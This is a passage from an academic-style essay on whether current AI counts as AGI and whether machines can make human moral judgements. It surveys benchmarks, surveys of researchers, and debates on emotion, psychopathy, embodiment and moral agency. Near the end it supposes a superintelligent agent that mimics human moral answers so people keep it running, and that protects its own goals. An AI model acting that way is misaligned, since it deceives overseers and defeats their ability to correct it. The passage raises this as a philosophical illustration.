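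None of these tests covers physical work, which is a large part of any economy. Anthropic tested Fable 5.2 on simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, and Hinchcliffe reports that it scored 64.9%, against 29.8% for Astra. A system that succeeds in a simulator is still far from being able to replace a plumber or a nurse. If physical work counts, AI is further from meeting OpenAI's definition than the scores for computer work suggest.

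### Jobs and interest rates

If machines already outperformed people at most paid work, employers should eventually hire fewer people. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Tsyvinski (2026) looked for this effect in 34.8 million American job advertisements. He estimated each listed company's exposure to AI agents by measuring how closely its share price moves with total weekly agent use. Companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher had 2.11% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months, and 3.20% lower over nine months. The effect was concentrated in non-senior jobs and was not statistically significant for senior ones.

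This is the sort of evidence that Aguilera Briones found missing for the economic definitions, but it is modest. The measure of exposure depends on investors' beliefs, which may reflect other changes at the same companies, and a slowdown of 2 or 3% is very far from machines doing most of the work.

Financial markets give another indirect indication. Economists argue that if AI were about to cause explosive growth, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would already have risen, as Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, explains. The usual model is

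r = ρ + θg,

where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth people expect in their spending, ρ measures their impatience, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. If θ is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% a year should raise the real rate by eight percentage points.

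Roytburg describes a market that was indifferent to Huang's announcement. That indifference is evidence that investors do not expect explosive growth, but it is not evidence against the existence of human-level AI. Kapoor and his co-authors argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capability. If they are right, a system could meet a strict definition of AGI years before growth or interest rates moved much.

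### Reactions to the September claims

Few of the people who commented on Astra disputed that it was a large advance. Most of the disagreement was about the term "AGI". Information Age reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", and Siegler thought Brockman was using it as one. Rebecca Johnson also criticised OpenAI's other definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". She asked which humans, at what tasks, and with which tools.

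Other critics questioned the evidence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported warnings from independent researchers and benchmark designers that Astra's record scores depended on heavy optimisation of its prompts. Gary Marcus had made a more general argument in an October 2025 lecture, which Buntz describes. He called LLMs "deeply flawed imitators", said they fail in unfamiliar situations, and argued that the gains from making them larger were fading. Since then, the best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen from 2.5% to 41.3%, which is hard to reconcile with fading progress, whatever caused the rise. His complaint about strange errors has held up better, as Astra's pilot experiment shows.

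Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school and, unlike Huang, does not sell processors, comes close to Huang's view. In November he tried Fable 5.2 on tasks that included starting a profitable business and doing original academic research. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he called it "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning that it is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy. Brockman also uses the word "jagged", so the two sides are closer than their headlines suggest. They mostly agree that the abilities are uneven, but disagree about whether to call such an uneven system AGI.

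### Surveys of researchers

Individual reactions come from people journalists chose to call. Surveys can reach a wider group, but the two best-known ones predate Astra and are now mainly of historical interest.

In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey on the future of AI research. About two-thirds of the 475 respondents were academics. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The question covered only one route to AGI, so a researcher who expected AGI in 2035 from some new method could have answered "very unlikely". People often overlook this and cite the result as evidence that three-quarters of experts doubt AGI is possible. The respondents were also volunteers, so the percentage may not hold for the whole field.

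For a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, Grace and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of about 15%. They asked respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told them to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, answers to the same question had put the 50% date at 2060.

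Other respondents answered a question about occupations instead of tasks. Their combined answer gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. Yet an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every occupation. If rewording the question can move the answer this far, the dates are not very reliable.

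Past forecasts have missed in both directions. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The researchers in AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, seem to have been too cautious about mathematics. Their median forecast for a machine to match the best students in the Putnam competition, an undergraduate mathematics contest, was about 2050, but in 2025 AI systems achieved gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The same researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as quickly as a shop assistant within about six years, but in 2022 robots were still far slower than people.

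So a survey is poor evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. It is somewhat better evidence about whether most researchers think such AI is possible. The AI Impacts respondents evidently did, since their combined forecast gave it better than even odds within this century or shortly after. But researchers form that opinion from arguments and test results that everyone else can examine, so their agreement is not a new reason to believe it. Nor would polling them in 2016 have shown that AI would succeed at mathematics before laundry.

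## Whether moral judgement needs feelings, a body and a human past

Many people who doubt that a machine's moral judgements could be human point out that people feel sympathy and guilt, have bodies that can be hurt, and descend from primates that lived in groups. If moral judgement depends on any of these, a machine without them might give the same verdict as a person but not make the same judgement.

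### The argument from feeling

Moral sentimentalism is the view that moral judgement rests on feelings such as sympathy, guilt and anger. The philosopher David Hume gave it a classic statement in the eighteenth century. He argued that however closely you examine a wilful murder, you will find only motives, actions and a death until you notice your own feeling of disapproval, which is where its wrongness lies. Hume also held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. On his view, a machine without feelings could not truly disapprove of murder, and even if somebody told it that murder was wrong, it would have no motive to prevent one.

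The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues ran experiments in which they asked people about a family that ate its dog after a car killed it. Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, cites their work as evidence that people judge such cases more by bodily and emotional reactions, such as disgust, than by reflection.

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, applies a Humean view to algorithms. A moral zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a moral person but feels nothing. It gives to charity and protects the weak, but takes no pleasure in helping and feels no guilt when it does harm. Véliz argues that nobody who has never felt pain can understand what it means to inflict it. If a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, the zombie may move, but Véliz doubts that the woman's pain is its reason. Its values would be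 items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. In her view, "entities that do not feel cannot value", and algorithms are in the same position as the zombie.

Véliz also expects such machines to make mistakes. A programmer who wanted a machine to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry, and the machine would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but new situations would keep requiring new exceptions. Like Dreyfus's argument about rules, this argument is much weaker against a machine that learns from examples. However, fine-tuning also relies on a stand-in for morality, which is the raters' approval.

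Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, disputes the premise about pain. Semler argues that a being that had never felt pain could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler compares this being to a blind person who has never seen red but can learn which things are red and why people associate the colour with anger. It would be too strict to say that she lacks the concept of red. People also understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though they cannot imagine what its suffering is like.

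The octopus example does not settle whether moral understanding needs feelings. Véliz requires only some experience of pain, and she accepts that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. Everybody who worries about octopuses has felt pain, so their concern cannot show what a being with no feelings would understand. Semler acknowledges that no being with moral understanding but no consciousness exists, so the claim that one is possible is partly speculative.

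### Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex

No known human is a moral zombie, but some people have lost part of their capacity for emotion. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six patients with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that people need for normal social emotions. They compared the patients' judgements about imaginary dilemmas with those of healthy people and of people with damage elsewhere in the brain.

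In some of the dilemmas, the only way to save several people was to do something repugnant, such as pushing a man into the path of a runaway trolley. The patients approved of such acts abnormally often. Philosophers call these verdicts utilitarian, because they favour the greatest total welfare. According to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, patients with this damage typically judge other moral dilemmas normally, such as whether to cheat on their taxes. Their judgements differ when the person deciding would have to inflict serious bodily harm.

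Six patients is a very small sample, but other researchers have found the same pattern. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites ten studies, including the original, of patients with this damage, other frontal lobe injuries, or a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes. Measurements of sweating, which indicate emotional arousal, also suggest that feeling affects moral judgement. In an experiment described in *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, healthy people who reacted more strongly to a dilemma were less willing to endorse harm for the greater good. The patients did not show this reaction before they endorsed harm.

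These results are good evidence that feeling influences some human verdicts, but they do not show that feeling makes those verdicts correct. A utilitarian would say that the patients were right about the trolley and that revulsion misled everyone else. Still, the patients did not judge as most people do. That difference matters for the sceptics' claim, which is about whether a machine's moral judgements would be human, not whether they would be good.

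The patients' treatment of intentions is harder to defend. The same review reports that they judge attempted and accidental harms mainly by the outcome. Someone who looked only at the outcome would find little to condemn in a man who put sugar in a friend's coffee believing it was poison, though most people would condemn him. However, the review suggests that these patients have trouble considering anything beyond what they currently perceive, including other people's intentions. The fault may therefore lie partly in their imagination and not only in their feelings.

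Another experiment counts against a simple explanation based on missing emotion. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that patients with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers more often than other people do, which looks like too much anger rather than too little. The game involved real money, the paper adds, whereas in the dilemmas the patients only said what somebody ought to do, so nobody knows whether they would really push the man.

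*Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found the opposite pattern in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region best known for its role in memory. These patients refused more often than the comparison group to harm one person in order to save many, and they showed more emotional arousal. This fits the idea that stronger feeling goes with refusing to do harm. But it also means that damage to a memory region can alter both the feeling and the verdict, so it would be a mistake to treat emotion as a separate part that a machine either has or lacks.

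Someone who suffers brain damage as an adult has already learnt a great deal about right and wrong with her feelings intact. Earlier damage seems worse. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that injuries to this part of the brain before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it. So feeling may matter more for acquiring a human morality than for keeping one. A machine that has never felt anything is in some ways more like the injured child than the injured adult, although it does not have to learn the way a child does.

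### Psychopaths and the difference between knowing and caring

Some philosophers compare a robot without feelings to a psychopath, who can state moral rules but does not care about them. In *The human biological advantage over AI*, Stewart (2024) thinks the comparison helps to explain why it would not be enough for an AI to act empathetically. Human psychopaths can also imitate empathy, which he says makes them particularly dangerous.

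Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include superficial charm, dishonesty, shallow emotions and a lack of guilt. The most widely used diagnostic tool is a 20-item checklist by the psychologist Robert Hare, who diagnoses psychopathy at a total score of 30 or more, according to *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths*. If people needed normal moral emotions to judge right and wrong, those with high scores should judge badly.

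In one test, people have to distinguish moral rules from conventions. Hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, while talking in class is wrong only because the teacher forbids it. The psychologist James Blair reported that a small group of psychopaths had trouble with this distinction, and he attributed their difficulty to their lack of empathy. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues later told offenders that exactly half of the acts on a list were moral violations and asked them to sort the list. Offenders with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse than the others.

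*Psychopaths and blame* criticises this design because telling people how many acts belong in each group makes the task easier. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the answers, and an intelligent person can learn how others distinguish the acts without making that distinction herself. Offenders who scored high on the emotional items of the checklist did worse. The overall result therefore shows that people with psychopathy can sort the acts with some help, but it does not show that a lack of feeling makes no difference.

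In 2010 researchers gave moral dilemmas to psychopaths, to healthy people of the same age and sex, and to delinquents who were not psychopaths. All three groups showed the same pattern of verdicts, judging it less permissible to harm someone through physical contact than indirectly, even though both acts would save more people than they killed. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care.

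Later work complicates that conclusion. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* lists four studies in which psychopathy had no effect on responses to dilemmas and three in which it was associated with more utilitarian answers. Its own experiment found a difference in what people would choose to do but not in what they judged to be right. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas miss the real deficit because they test abstract principles. When its researchers asked separately about causing physical harm and causing emotional distress, they found that psychopathy affected people's judgements. Another study, reviewed in *Beyond Trolleyology*, compared what people personally found acceptable with what they thought society would accept, and suggested that psychopathy is related to both.

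Psychopaths generally seem to differ from other people much more in their behaviour than in their moral verdicts. This supports Hume's view of motivation more than his view of moral judgement. It also makes it plausible that a machine could learn most human verdicts without feeling anything, because people with severely reduced moral emotions evidently learn a great many of them. But psychopaths are not moral zombies, since they feel pleasure, anger and some pain. Véliz can reply that this remaining experience is enough for them to learn what harm is. She also cites evidence that the most callous psychopaths tend to be the least sensitive to pain.

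### Bodies and the meaning of moral words

Another argument holds that words such as "murder" and "remorse" get their meaning from a way of life that only vulnerable creatures share. People grieve for the dead, feel haunted by what they have done, and can tell from a face or a tone of voice whether an apology is serious. A speaker who has no face and cannot die can produce the sentence "I am sorry I killed him", but it is unclear what would make it a sincere expression of remorse. On this view, a machine could not mean such things until it became much more like a human being and could take part in much richer relationships than a typed conversation.

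This argument may be only prejudice against unfamiliar bodies. Its defenders answer that it depends on the conditions under which moral concepts make sense, not on how people happen to react to machines, and that people have no other moral concepts. But some of these conditions matter less than others. A completely paralysed woman who communicates through a computer has no expressive face or voice, yet nobody doubts that she can feel remorse. If something about the body is essential, it is more likely to be the capacity to suffer and die than an expressive face or voice.

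Stewart thinks moral judgement requires a central nervous system. He argues that people know murder is wrong because they can feel something of how terrible it is, not because they have assigned it a negative number. He expects any ethics an AI developed to be unreliable, since the AI could abandon it as soon as it calculated that something else was better. He also says that nobody could manufacture or simulate a nervous system. This is a very strong claim, since even Searle allowed that an artificial device might have the causal powers of a brain.

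Feelings are not always a reliable guide, either. Fear and anger cause people to do things they later condemn. Semler cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin's suggestion that robot weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they would not be frightened or frustrated. If Arkin were right, robots might behave better than humans, but that would not make their judgement human.

### Cruz's argument that intelligence brings a shared morality

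Cruz agrees that human morality depends on having a body, but he thinks any machine with truly general intelligence would need one too. He relies on embodied cognition, a research programme in cognitive science that treats thinking as something the brain does together with the body and its surroundings. For example, the nerve cells that control a leech's swimming fire too slowly for it to swim effectively unless it gets feedback from the water. Cruz thinks a convincing virtual body would be enough for a machine.

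An intelligent machine with a body would then face three conditions that he regards as the foundations of morality:

- Resources are limited, so its goals can conflict with those of others.
- It needs to work with other intelligent beings to get most of what it wants.
- It lives among tools, writing and customs that many people have built up together.

Any being in this position has to find some answer to questions about fairness, returning favours and punishing cheats. Cruz concludes that such machines' values would probably vary no more than human values do.

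Cruz's conditions show why machines that live among people would need some rules for getting along with them, but not that those rules would be the same as ours. He lists conflict and deception among the ways two agents might settle a dispute over resources. A confidence trickster also lives with limited resources, depends on other people and knows their customs very well, but still deceives them. Cruz's argument makes it likely that an embodied machine would understand what human morality is for, but we would need a further reason to think the machine would adopt it.

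The claim about bodies is also weaker than it was in 2019. Systems without bodies have since proved famous theorems and matched professional forecasters, though they remain much less capable at physical work. Cruz could reply that these systems are not yet fully intelligent, and he does say that an intelligence too different from ours would not seem like intelligence to us. But if sharing our moral outlook is part of what he means by "intelligent", then his claim that intelligent machines would share it is true by definition. People who define human-level AI by its abilities could accept that claim and still worry about machines that have those abilities but not our moral outlook.

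### A human past

In *Just an Artifact*, Bryson and Kime describe ethics as something that evolved to help hold human societies together. It needs little outside enforcement because most people police themselves. Much of this self-restraint comes from identifying with others, most strongly with family, then with neighbours and people who seem similar. Some parts of ethics are nearly universal, such as the prohibition of murder, while others are accidents of history.

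They argue that people are therefore wrong to expect an intelligent machine to want power, love or company. Humans evolved to have both intelligence and these desires, but intelligence can exist without them. The chess computer Deep Blue could beat nearly everyone, but its program contained no representation of power or of human society. Their argument directly challenges Cruz, because it implies that a machine could be very capable and still lack the motives that make human cooperation moral.

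Its situation would also differ from ours. Bryson and Kime point out that people can copy a computer system and keep a backup, whereas a dead person cannot be restored. If a society of machines could restore any member from the previous night's copy, they might develop strict rules against corrupting one another's backups but regard destroying one another as a minor nuisance. Limited resources and the need to cooperate would have given them a morality, but killing would matter less in it than it does in ours.

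Dorobantu (2024), in *A for Artificial, but Also Alien*, assumes for the sake of argument that an AI has become conscious, and still expects its virtues to be strange. It might remember everything, inspect all its own reasons, and think so fast that time seemed to pass ten thousand times more slowly than it does for us. It could be almost endlessly patient, but patience is a virtue in people partly because they have to overcome the urge to hurry, which the machine might not feel. Even where its behaviour looked virtuous, its motives would probably be unlike a human's.

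Dorobantu presents this as speculation, and present systems do not closely resemble the one he imagines. Astra, for instance, did much better at unfamiliar games when software preserved its reasoning between moves, and a being with perfect memory would not need that help. He also allows that engineers could deliberately give a machine human limitations. Still, his argument shows that consciousness alone would not make a machine's moral life human. Someone who answered Véliz by building a machine that could suffer would still need to know what made it suffer and what it wanted.

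### Learning from other people's feelings

An LLM learns from the writing of people, who have feelings, bodies and a human past. Its moral judgements therefore need not come from its own nature, contrary to the assumption behind the arguments from feeling and from origin. It can learn that most people recoil from pushing a man in front of a trolley, and it can give the usual verdict without recoiling. So even if it feels less than the brain-damaged patients do, it need not share their unusual verdicts.

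The progress of chatbots supports this reply. In *Psychopathic Killer Robots!*, Novelli proposed that a machine's competent use of moral language would be evidence that it had feelings. He reasoned that psychopaths misuse such language because they lack the emotions that go with it. One murderer told Hare that his victim had benefited by learning "a hard lesson about life". A Google chatbot of the time used moral language far less competently. When asked what was immoral, it replied, "the fact that you have a child."

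LLMs now discuss morality fluently, which under Novelli's test would be evidence that they have feelings. But their training on human writing could explain this fluency even if they feel nothing, so Maudlin's point about evidence of intelligence applies here too. If that explanation is correct, though, machines can use moral language competently without feeling anything, which also counts against the sceptic.

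Stewart considers the suggestion that an AI could simply adopt human ethics, and answers that its empathy would only be simulated. Dorobantu has a similar reservation. A person who says "I know how you feel" usually means that she has been hurt too, so a machine that said it would mislead its listener. This is a fair objection to that sentence, but not to everything a machine might say about right and wrong. If a machine told Ruth that it was acceptable to break a promise in order to help an injured stranger, and gave the stranger's pain as the reason, it would not be claiming ever to have been in pain.

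The comparison with psychopaths also has limits. A psychopath who steals from his mother lacks sympathy for her, but he also wants the money. A machine without feelings might have no such desire to compete with what it had learnt about morality. That would remove one common cause of wrongdoing, but it would not give the machine a reason to do right, and training might give it other harmful tendencies.

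### Membership of a moral community

In *What are the moral implications of intelligent AGI?*, Boden asks what would change if people accepted a human-level AI as a member of their moral community. They would take its interests into account, as they do with animals. They would praise and blame it, and expect this to affect its later decisions. They would also argue with it about moral questions and perhaps take its advice.

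These practices have different requirements. Boden thinks people's concern for the machine's interests would depend largely on whether they believed it was conscious and had feelings. Praise and blame make sense only if the machine can learn from them, much as a child or a dog learns to behave. Serious moral argument requires confidence that specifically moral considerations can sway the machine, and philosophers disagree about what that means. People could therefore have good reason to discuss a moral problem with a machine while doubting that switching it off could wrong it.

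Boden notes that most people find it absurd to admit a machine to the moral community. She thinks they may well be right, but that no uncontroversial philosophical argument supports them, because the concepts involved, such as freedom, responsibility and the self, are disputed even when applied to humans.

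## Whether a machine can judge for moral reasons and hold human values

Many objections to autonomous weapons concern faults that better engineering could remove, such as poor target recognition. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) present two objections intended to hold however good the engineering becomes. The first is that nobody can write morality down as a code, so a machine that runs on code cannot exercise moral judgement. The second is that even a machine that always chose well would not choose for the right reasons. A machine could overcome the first objection and still face the second, so they need separate treatment.

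### Rules and examples

Danaher (2015), in *Should we stop killer robots?*, sets out the objection about codes as a short argument:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that somebody could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore no machine can exercise moral judgement.

Purves and his co-authors focus mostly on the second premise. They cite the philosopher John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that applying any set of moral rules mechanically, however subtle the rules, would seem wrong in some cases. The woman who broke her promise to help a friend move house did so because she had found an injured stranger. The rule "keep your promises unless somebody is hurt" excuses her, but it would also excuse her for stopping over a grazed knee. Changing "hurt" to "seriously hurt" fixes that, but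 the rule would still excuse her for stopping for a man with a broken leg whom a doctor is already treating. Jonathan Dancy goes further than McDowell and argues that moral judgement does not use general principles at all.

Danaher objects that learning from examples may avoid this problem, as with Dreyfus's argument about rules. The argument he objects to also seems to use "codifiable" in two senses. A skill might be codifiable because a person could write down principles for others to follow, or only because some program could reproduce it, even if nobody could read the program. A trained neural network is a code in the second sense. McDowell's cases show that morality is probably not codifiable in the first sense, but a machine needs it to be codifiable only in the second.

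In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan make a similar point with the board game Go, which machines have learnt to play expertly. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. A Go program can improve by playing against itself because each game has a clear winner. A machine judging whether to excuse the woman has no such result to learn from, so it has to learn from people's opinions, which conflict.

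Groff and Symons (2023), in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, think that even machines that learn lack what Aristotle called *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation requires. In their view, practical wisdom involves neither following rules nor generalising from cases, so a machine does not acquire it by generalising from a million examples.

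This is a better argument against modern AI than the original one, but it depends partly on how practical wisdom is defined. If it is defined as something that no generalisation can capture, a learning machine cannot have it, but it becomes less obvious that people do. Children learn about fairness largely from examples, and we expect a wise person to judge similar cases similarly. If Groff and Symons are right about people, experiments should show machines going wrong mainly in cases unlike any they have encountered, where a wise person would still judge well.

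### Acting for the right reasons

The other objection is that even if autonomous weapons made moral decisions as good as ours, using them would be wrong, because they cannot act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. Simpson (2024) summarises this objection in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, but thinks it unsound. Purves and colleagues compare such a weapon to a sociopathic soldier. He may obey every rule of war, but the moral reasons for the rules mean nothing to him, and most people would be uneasy about sending him to fight.

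Purves and his co-authors accept that other considerations can outweigh this objection. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow and misreads the battlefield, and so picks the wrong target 20% of the time. The machine in his example has no grasp of moral reasons but picks the wrong target only 5% of the time. Using the soldier for a thousand attacks would mean 150 more wrong targets. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, adds that soldiers do not always act ideally either. These are good arguments against banning the weapons, but a machine could be the better choice without acting for moral reasons.

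Philosophers disagree about what acting for a reason requires. On a demanding account, an agent has to regard something as a reason, which involves an attitude such as a belief. Purves and his co-authors deny that AI has such attitudes. On a less demanding account, the reason only has to control what the agent does. If the woman stopped because the stranger was in pain, she would have walked on if he had just been resting. If she stopped to impress a neighbour, she would have walked on if the street had been empty. Researchers could test a machine the same way, by changing the facts and checking whether it acts differently, without first deciding whether it has beliefs.

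Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, takes a position between these two. On this view, a moral agent does not need consciousness, but it must notice morally relevant features, recognise them as moral reasons, and let them govern its behaviour. Semler thinks that chatbots fine-tuned on human ratings fail to recognise moral reasons as such. Such a chatbot avoids sexist answers because raters marked them down, and it would have produced them if the raters had liked them. Semler compares it to a man who does what morality requires for a non-moral reason, keeping a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him.

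The comparison assumes that whatever shaped a tendency is also the reason for it now. Evolution favoured parents whose children survived, but a father who gets up for a crying baby does it for the baby's sake, not to spread his genes. Similarly, training on raters' approval could have produced a system that now responds to cruelty itself. Semler acknowledges that children also learn partly through praise and scolding, but replies that they grow up able to reflect critically on moral principles, while AI systems trained on ratings do not seem to develop this ability.

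That reply depends on what AI systems can do, and Semler's evidence is from 2024 or earlier. Semler cites models that failed to multiply long numbers and models that gave up correct answers when users objected with bad arguments. Models have since proved famous theorems, so a general inability to reason is no longer a plausible explanation. But skill at mathematics does not show that a model would criticise the moral views its raters rewarded, or keep to its own conclusion when the raters disliked it. Semler also thinks that artificial moral agents are possible in principle, so the objection applies to particular systems, not to all machines.

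### Standing behind a judgement

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines a man named Adam whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will most likely live for another decade in poorer health. If they do not, he will most likely die, and his organs could save three people. Zack, a utilitarian philosopher, spent his career arguing for the greatest good of the greatest number but often put his own family first, and he left no instructions. Adam consults an app that reproduces, with astounding accuracy, the advice a panel of ethicists would give, then follows its suggestion and sleeps soundly.

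Sparrow calls this a caricature of moral reasoning. He contrasts Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a mechanic decide how to repair his car. Neither seems shallow, because it does not matter who solves a problem in arithmetic or engineering. But the decision about Zack belongs to Adam. If he comes to think it was wrong, he will feel remorse, and having followed the best available advice will not relieve it.

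Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow also argues that the force of moral advice depends on who gives it. A woman who once had to make this decision about her own father can advise Adam with what Sparrow calls moral authority. Her words may be profound even if they would be banal on a tea towel. A machine lacks this authority because it has not lived a life that could show it understands what is at stake, and because it has no expressive face and body, so it can advise Adam only as a book can. Sparrow also thinks a machine could not feel remorse, so no decision it made would be a decision *for it* in the way that Adam's is for him, and the people who design and use the machine would be doing all the ethics.

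The story makes a better case against letting an app decide for Adam than against the app itself, because he would have been just as shallow if he had telephoned the panel of ethicists and obeyed them. Moral authority also seems unnecessary for moral judgement. A sheltered nineteen-year-old may have nothing useful to tell Adam about losing a parent, but she can judge that it would be wrong to let Zack die to inherit his house. An argument in an anonymous letter could change Adam's mind even if he knew nothing about the writer's life.

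Sparrow could reply that the teenager and the letter-writer are both answerable for what they say. Other people can ask them to justify it and blame them if it was careless, and they can come to regret it. Answerability is a more plausible requirement for moral judgement than authority, and a machine might meet part of it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes, so useful ones would have to interpret human blame and respond to it properly. A robot that did this would do some of what remorse leads people to do, but it would still lack the kind of life Sparrow has in mind, one that guilt could ruin and forgiveness could transform.

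### Moral agents without minds

Some philosophers define moral agency in a way that requires none of this. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, propose a "mind-less morality" that separates moral agency from moral responsibility. They define an agent as something that responds to its surroundings, can change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules that govern those changes. An agent is good if all its actions respect a threshold set on its observable behaviour, and evil if any action violates it.

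A program might, for example, adjust the doses of a drug for hospital patients and learn from the results. If the threshold is the highest safe dose, the program counts as a good moral agent as long as it never exceeds that dose, even if it has no free will or mental states. This is a practical way to describe software that can do harm, but whoever chose the threshold made the moral judgement, and the program's good record would not show that it was judging anything.

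In their book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen set a goal between this and a full human conscience. They distinguished operational morality, in which designers build safe behaviour into a machine, from functional morality, in which the machine itself takes moral considerations into account. In *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010), Allen asked what a battlefield robot or a bank's computer would have to know to make decisions that "a human moral agent would endorse". He thought a full set of moral capacities was a long way off, and wanted people to discuss whether a machine with some of them would be better than one with none.

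Formosa and Ryan defend the development of what they call artificial moral agents. Such a machine makes ethical judgements and acts on them in new situations without a person's help. To say which machines they mean, they use a scale by the philosopher James Moor:

- An ethical impact agent merely has effects that matter morally, like a kettle that can burn someone.
- An implicit ethical agent behaves well by design, like a cash machine that gives out the right money.
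- An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and decides on the basis of them.
- A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about things).

Formosa and Ryan mostly defend explicit ethical agents. Their simplest example is a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash, so it counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number. Safety features alone cannot determine whose safety comes first, and there is no time to ask a person. They suggest that if the car is not responsible for the result, the law can hold its maker or owner responsible, much as it does a dog's owner. That would determine who pays compensation, but it would not answer Sparrow's question of whether the car could be sorry.

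Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, object that an explicit ethical agent is only following an algorithm. They argue that it can choose the means to a goal but not the goal, and that it is an accident that its algorithm expresses an ethical rule and not a mechanical one. This seems right about the car, which would run in the same way if its rule had nothing to do with ethics. It is less convincing as a general principle, because people did not choose to care about pain either. They begin with some concerns, acquire others from their families, and revise a few of them by thinking. The objection would be much weaker against a machine that could revise its goals in response to moral arguments.

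### Intelligence and final goals

If a machine did form its own goals, they might not be human ones. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. His examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible. He allows a few exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

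By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve things. The standard formula for rational choice shows why this skill can serve any goal. An agent chooses the action a that maximises

Σ P(o | a) · U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(o) is how much the agent wants it. A more intelligent agent estimates the probabilities better and considers more actions, but nothing in the formula restricts what U can be.

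The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible. It is often taken as a reason to expect inhuman values in AI, but it gives no probability that a system trained on human writing will end up with a goal like counting grains of sand. It also implies that great intelligence could go with human values, and Bostrom says that an accurate emulation of a person's brain might inherit that person's motives. Under the thesis, though, intelligence alone can't be relied on to produce good values.

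It also makes matching answers weaker evidence of shared goals. A very intelligent sand-counter could learn to predict Ruth's verdicts and her reasons, and could repeat them whenever this persuaded people to leave it running. Even if its answers matched hers perfectly, it would abandon the injured stranger as soon as helping him interfered with the counting. Researchers can therefore learn little about a machine's final goals from matching answers unless they also observe what it does when its goals and its answers conflict.

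Bostrom adds that an agent normally has a reason to protect its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. An exception is an agent whose final goals include becoming more compassionate. People often let their values drift, so a machine that began with a perfect copy of today's human values might keep them after people had changed their minds.

### Reason, moral truth and human judgement

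Moral rationalists think that reason itself would correct the sand-counter. Immanuel Kant held that moral requirements bind every rational being, human or not. One of his examples is a man who borrows money by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, so the man cannot consistently want everyone to follow his policy. The argument does not appeal to human feelings, so if it works, an intelligent machine could follow it as well as a person could, and a fully rational machine would act on it.

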